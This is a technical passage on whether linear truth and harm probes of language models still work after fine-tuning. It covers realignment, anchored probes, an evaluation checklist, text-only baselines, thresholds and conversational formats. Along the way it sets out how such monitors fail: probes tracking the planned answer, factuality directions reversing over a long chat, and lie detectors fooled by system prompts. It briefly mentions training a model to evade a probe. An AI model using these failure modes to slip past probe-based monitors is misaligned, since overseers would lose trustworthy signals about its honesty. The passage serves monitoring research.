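The repaired probe's score, w·(Ax′) + b, equals (Aᵀw)·x′ + b, so it is a linear probe on the new model with weights Aᵀw. It therefore can't separate the classes better than the best possible linear probe on those activations. If the signal has weakened, as it may have in the coding run, realignment can recover only the part of the loss that came from movement.

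The method also needs many prompts and the old model's activations on them, either saved in advance or computed with a copy that still runs. A full map for activations with 3,584 entries has 12.8 million numbers to fit. With fewer than 3,584 prompts, many different maps will usually match every pair perfectly but give different results on new inputs. Penalizing large entries in the map, or restricting it to rotations, would reduce this problem.

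Realignment may also hide a real change. Suppose training has made a model represent Harry Potter as real, and the prompts used to fit the map include statements about him. Because the map is fitted to turn the new activations into the old ones, the repaired probe's output may reflect what the old model believed. The prompts should therefore avoid anything the training was meant to change.

For truth probes on simple facts, refitting is usually easier than any of these repairs, because a list of labelled statements about cities takes little work to make. Realignment is more attractive when labels are hard to get or many probes share a layer. These results do not cover training aimed at the probe itself, such as training a model to evade it.

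### Measuring angles to a set of examples

Another approach is to build the probe so that it depends less on the model's coordinates in the first place. Bakker and Louizos choose a few hundred example prompts as "anchors" and describe each activation by its angle to each anchor's activation:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

Here h(x) is the activation for input x, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors. The probe is trained on these k angles instead of the activation itself. In the "global" version, h(x) is one long vector made by joining the activations from many layers.

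Suppose two anchors lie at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane, and a statement lies at 30 degrees. Its angles to the anchors are 30 and 60 degrees. If fine-tuning rotates everything by 40 degrees, the anchors move to 40 and 130 and the statement to 70, so the angles are still 30 and 60. A probe that uses these angles therefore gives the same output after the rotation. The method can also work between models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, because the probe's input is k angles, one per anchor, in both models.

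In the XSTest experiment, global anchored probes lost much less AUC after fine-tuning than ordinary probes did. On the 3B model, they lost 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.08 to 0.10 for ordinary probes. On the 7B model, they lost at most 0.012, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for ordinary probes.

However, cancelled rotation doesn't explain this success, because Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the original model. In the example above, the statement's angles would then have changed from 30 and 60 to 70 and 20. When they recomputed the anchors with the updated model, as the rotation argument requires, the global probes did no better on the whole and sometimes did worse. On the 7B model, anchored probes that used a single layer were less stable than ordinary probes, losing up to 0.13. The benefit may therefore come largely from combining six layers, which reduces the effect of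 damage to any one of them. Their comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe trained on the same six layers together, which would test this.

The method also works only if the probe was trained on angles from the start, so repairing an ordinary probe means retraining it on the labelled data.

Bakker and Louizos also moved anchored probes between unrelated instruct models. One of these probes is similar to a truth probe: it predicts which option is correct just before the model answers a multiple-choice question. On two-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the transferred probe matched the target model's own anchored probe, with an AUC of 0.962. On TruthfulQA, the transferred probe's AUC was 0.731, compared with 0.891 for the target's own probe. Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance.

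As in Du and colleagues' tests, the transferred probes may partly be detecting the answer that the model is about to give, rather than the truth. That would explain why probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.98 or more, while probes for the correct option transferred worst to the models that answered least accurately. Transferred TruthfulQA probes were near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on those questions, even though a probe trained on that model worked well.

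Anchors can also fail for a property that the new model clearly represents. Bakker and Louizos took probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem and applied them to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The transferred probes had an AUC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model's own anchored activations reached 0.787.

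## How can one check that a given probe has really transferred?

To check whether a truth probe has transferred, one runs it unchanged on the tuned model, using statements on topics it hasn't seen. One then compares its score with those of a probe fitted on the tuned model and a classifier that reads only the text. The angle between the two models' directions can't replace this test, because a probe can keep working after a large rotation. For one base model, one tuned model and one probe, the procedure is:

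1. Give both models exactly the same tokens, and read the activations at the same token and layer.
2. Choose the layer without using the test data.
3. Fit the probe on the base model, then apply its weights, offset and scaling unchanged to the tuned model.
4. Fit a second probe on the tuned model with the same statements, layer and method.
5. Test both probes on a dataset that played no part in fitting them or choosing the layer.
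6. Train a text-only classifier on the same training statements and test it on the same dataset.
7. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test statements.
8. Check the threshold separately from the AUC.

Tsatsos follows most of this procedure, but for harmful requests. Du and colleagues' tests of truth probes lack the last three steps.

### Changing only the model

Giving both models identical tokens separates the effect of post-training from the effect of the prompt. In Tsatsos's study, the prompts were plain text with no chat markers or start token, and all the models in a family split them into the same tokens.

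Picking the layer with the best test score makes a probe look better than it is. If 32 layers were equally good and each measured AUC had an independent error with standard deviation 0.02, the best score would be about 0.04 too high on average. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it could still hide a modest loss from transfer. Tsatsos instead holds out one group of training prompts at a time and picks the layer that does best on the held-out groups.

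The statements used to choose the layer should also vary in form. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative city statements classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe had an AUC near 0 on negated versions, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Someone who chose the layer using only affirmative sentences could therefore transfer a probe that never tracked truth in general.

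Keeping the base model's scaling matters because recentring the tuned model's activations can hide a shift and makes the result depend on the mix of statements. Suppose true statements score 1 and false ones −1. In a balanced set the average is 0, and a cut-off at 0 works well. If 90 per cent of the statements are false, the average is −0.8, and subtracting it moves the true statements to 1.8 and the false ones to −0.2. The false statements are then so close to the cut-off that a little noise will push many of them over it.

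The probe fitted on the tuned model shows how much of any poor result comes from the move.

### What a classifier can learn from the words alone

A frozen probe can match the tuned model's own probe because both have learned the same shortcut. *False Sense of Security* (2025) gives an example with probes for malicious requests. In three model families, probes on both the base and instruct versions were about 99 per cent accurate on data similar to their training data, but 33 to 47 per cent accurate on a different dataset. That study didn't move probes between models, but these probes could have scored very well in a transfer test that used only data similar to their training data.

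A text-only classifier helps detect such shortcuts. It is trained on the same statements and labels as the probe, but its inputs are counts of words and short letter sequences instead of activations. If it scores as well as the probe, the probe's result is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the wording. This check matters particularly for transfer because a tuned model still has to represent which words it has read. A probe that detects the word "ninety" may well keep working after post-training, even if the model's representation of truth changes.

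In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calls the text-only score a floor and computes it for Marks and Tegmark's truth probes. Garg trains several kinds of classifier on each statement's words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters, and chooses among them using held-out training statements. On most datasets, a classifier trained and tested on the same data does little better than chance. But it is 97 to 99 per cent accurate on number comparisons such as "Ninety-six is larger than sixty-six", because a sentence that starts with "ninety" and ends with a smaller number word is usually true.

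Transfer between datasets is a harder test for the text-only classifier, since most verbal cues don't carry over. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with the published accuracies of mass-mean probes on two Llama 2 models.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
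| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording can't explain the probes' success in the top two rows. Garg measures a probe's gain over the floor as a share of the largest possible gain, (probe − floor) / (1 − floor). For the top row this is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94 per cent.

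In the bottom row, the text-only classifier gets every test statement wrong because a sentence that starts with "ninety" is usually true in the "larger than" set and false in the "smaller than" set. The 13B model's probe does almost as badly, which suggests that it learned something like "the first number is bigger" rather than truth.

The 0.35 for negated cities has a different cause. The negated set repeats every city and country from the training set with "not" added and the label reversed, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs gives wrong answers. A simpler linear classifier stays near chance, at 0.47, so this floor depends on the choice of classifier. Garg compares the accuracies directly, without the formula, when a floor is well below chance.

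All these floors are for transfer between datasets within one model. For a base and chat pair, one would have to recompute the floor from the statements used to train and test that pair's probes. One floor is enough if both models read the same statements, but if each model writes its own answers, the texts differ and each model needs its own floor. A low floor is only a partial safeguard, because a stronger text classifier might find cues that word counts miss.

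Tsatsos's results show why one test set isn't enough, even when the probe is compared with a text-only classifier. On XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, and the base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier scored 0.640, and the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The lead was smallest on Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe's uncertainty interval overlapped with the classifier's. That frozen probe gained 0.042 AUC when Tsatsos moved it to the distilled model, so a probe can transfer without loss even if it scores little better than a text-only classifier.

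### Uncertainty and the threshold

Small test sets make small losses hard to detect. With 250 true and 250 false statements and an AUC of 0.95, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.93 to 0.97. Tsatsos estimates such intervals on the independent prompts by bootstrapping. He draws a new set of the same size from the test prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. He does this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

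To compare a frozen probe with the tuned model's own probe, one should score both on each resampled set and record the difference. The two probes tend to do poorly on the same statements, so the difference usually varies less than either score. Statements about the same city should enter or leave the sample together, since they aren't independent. Deciding beforehand how large a loss is acceptable also helps, because an interval of −0.06 to +0.02 for the difference includes zero but doesn't rule out a loss of 0.05.

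This interval accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of test statements. A different training set could give a different probe, and testing more statements on one pair of models would still give evidence about only that pair.

The threshold needs a separate check because post-training can shift all the scores without changing the AUC. Something like this may have happened to Tsatsos's probes. At their default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts in the base models and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled models, but their AUC on the same benchmark changed by at most 0.042.

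A threshold can also fail on new text when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold for each base model's probe so that it caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same thresholds caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Anyone using a truth probe to flag falsehoods therefore has to test the threshold on the tuned model and on the kind of text it will be used on. Resetting the false-alarm rate requires only true statements. For a rate of 5 per cent, one sets the threshold at the score that 5 per cent of them fall below. Measuring how many falsehoods the probe then catches requires false statements too.

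### Conversations are the main gap

A probe can pass all these checks on plain text and still fail on a deployed assistant. Du and colleagues' truth tests and Tsatsos's study used only plain text, but an assistant reads conversations in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers for who is speaking. The last tokens before a reply are usually markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. In DeepSeek-R1, they also include a marker that opens the model's reasoning, according to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026). If a probe was fitted at the full stop of a sentence, its training data included no activations from these tokens.

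Giving the base model the same chat template doesn't always solve the problem. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. Testing the frozen probe on the tuned model twice, once on plain text and once in the template, is more informative. Comparing the base and tuned models on plain text shows the effect of the changed weights, and comparing the tuned model's two scores shows the effect of the format. *As a Language Model* (2026) similarly tests models with and without the template to study how they refer to themselves.

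The position of a falsehood in a conversation can greatly affect how well a probe detects it. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) tested probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in three formats, with the assistant's replies written in advance. Probes trained on bare statements worked quite well when the conversation ended on the true or false claim, but very poorly when more small talk followed it. Probes trained on the short conversations also did poorly on the longer ones.

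Ichmoukhamedov and Martens then ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to judge whether it contained lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations, though it slightly reduced accuracy on some short ones. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit comes from ending every input the same way and part from asking about lies. A monitor could add such a phrase to a copy of the conversation, though each check would require extra computation.

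Their experiment varies the format but not the model version, so it doesn't show whether a base model's probe would do worse in conversations than a chat model's own probe. They also centre the activations separately for each format and topic, so, as they point out, the probe can't classify a single new conversation until someone finds a suitable offset.

A long dialogue can also change a probe's results on some topics and not others. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. In one of them, the assistant makes unusual claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The factuality direction still separated right from wrong answers to general science questions, but it ranked wrong answers above right ones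 on the conversation's own subject. A test that puts only city facts at the end of a long chat would miss this reversal. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the probe has failed or the model now represents the claims differently.

When the test conversations include system prompts, true and false replies should appear under the same ones. Otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. System prompts can also lower a frozen probe's accuracy. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) places both a factual answer and a flat-earther's answer under a flat-earther prompt, for example, and many earlier probes failed on these pairs. The paper also tests whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. In one example, the model is told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe is tested on "(13)", which is correct but in the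 wrong format, and "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right format. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of three tests of this general kind.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on a base model, using plain sentences on four topics, and tests it on 600 sentences about two new topics. She decides beforehand to accept a loss of up to 0.05 AUC compared with a probe refitted on the tuned model. The original probe scores 0.95 on the base model. On the tuned model, the same probe, frozen, scores 0.93 and the refitted one 0.95, while the text-only classifier scores 0.56. The interval for the frozen probe's loss, 0.005 to 0.035, is within her limit. She can conclude that the probe's direction has transferred to this tuned model for plain sentences of this kind, with a small loss.

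Other scores would have justified other conclusions:

| Own probe, base model | Frozen probe, tuned model | Refitted probe, tuned model | Text only | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.56 | The signal is still there, but the old probe no longer fits it. Refit or realign the probe. |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.56 | A linear probe can no longer read truth well at this layer. Try other layers and tokens. |
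| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | The words could explain every score. Repeat the test with different statements. |
| 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.56 | The move cost almost nothing, but the probe was poor to begin with. |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.56 | The frozen probe follows something that now runs opposite to truth. Look for a confound in its training data. |

The pattern in the bottom row could arise if the tuned model gives false answers and the probe has learned to detect the planned answer. Jayabahu calls this ambiguity perfect aliasing.

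Next she checks the threshold, which she set on the base model to flag 5 per cent of true sentences as false. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal spread, that threshold also catches 75 per cent of the false sentences. On the tuned model, the true sentences score 0.8 standard deviations lower on average than on the base model. With the frozen probe's AUC of 0.93, the old threshold flags about 20 per cent of true sentences and 89 per cent of false ones. She therefore has to reset it before using the probe as an alarm.

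Finally, she puts the same sentences into the chat template, where the frozen probe scores 0.80 and a probe refitted on chat activations scores 0.93. Since the frozen probe scored 0.93 on the tuned model's plain text, the new loss comes from the format. To check whether fitting the probe on the base model contributes to that loss, she applies the probe fitted on the tuned model's plain text to the chat version. If it also scores about 0.80, the format lowers both probes' scores and she should train on conversations. If it scores 0.92, the probe from the base model has a weakness that appears only in chat.
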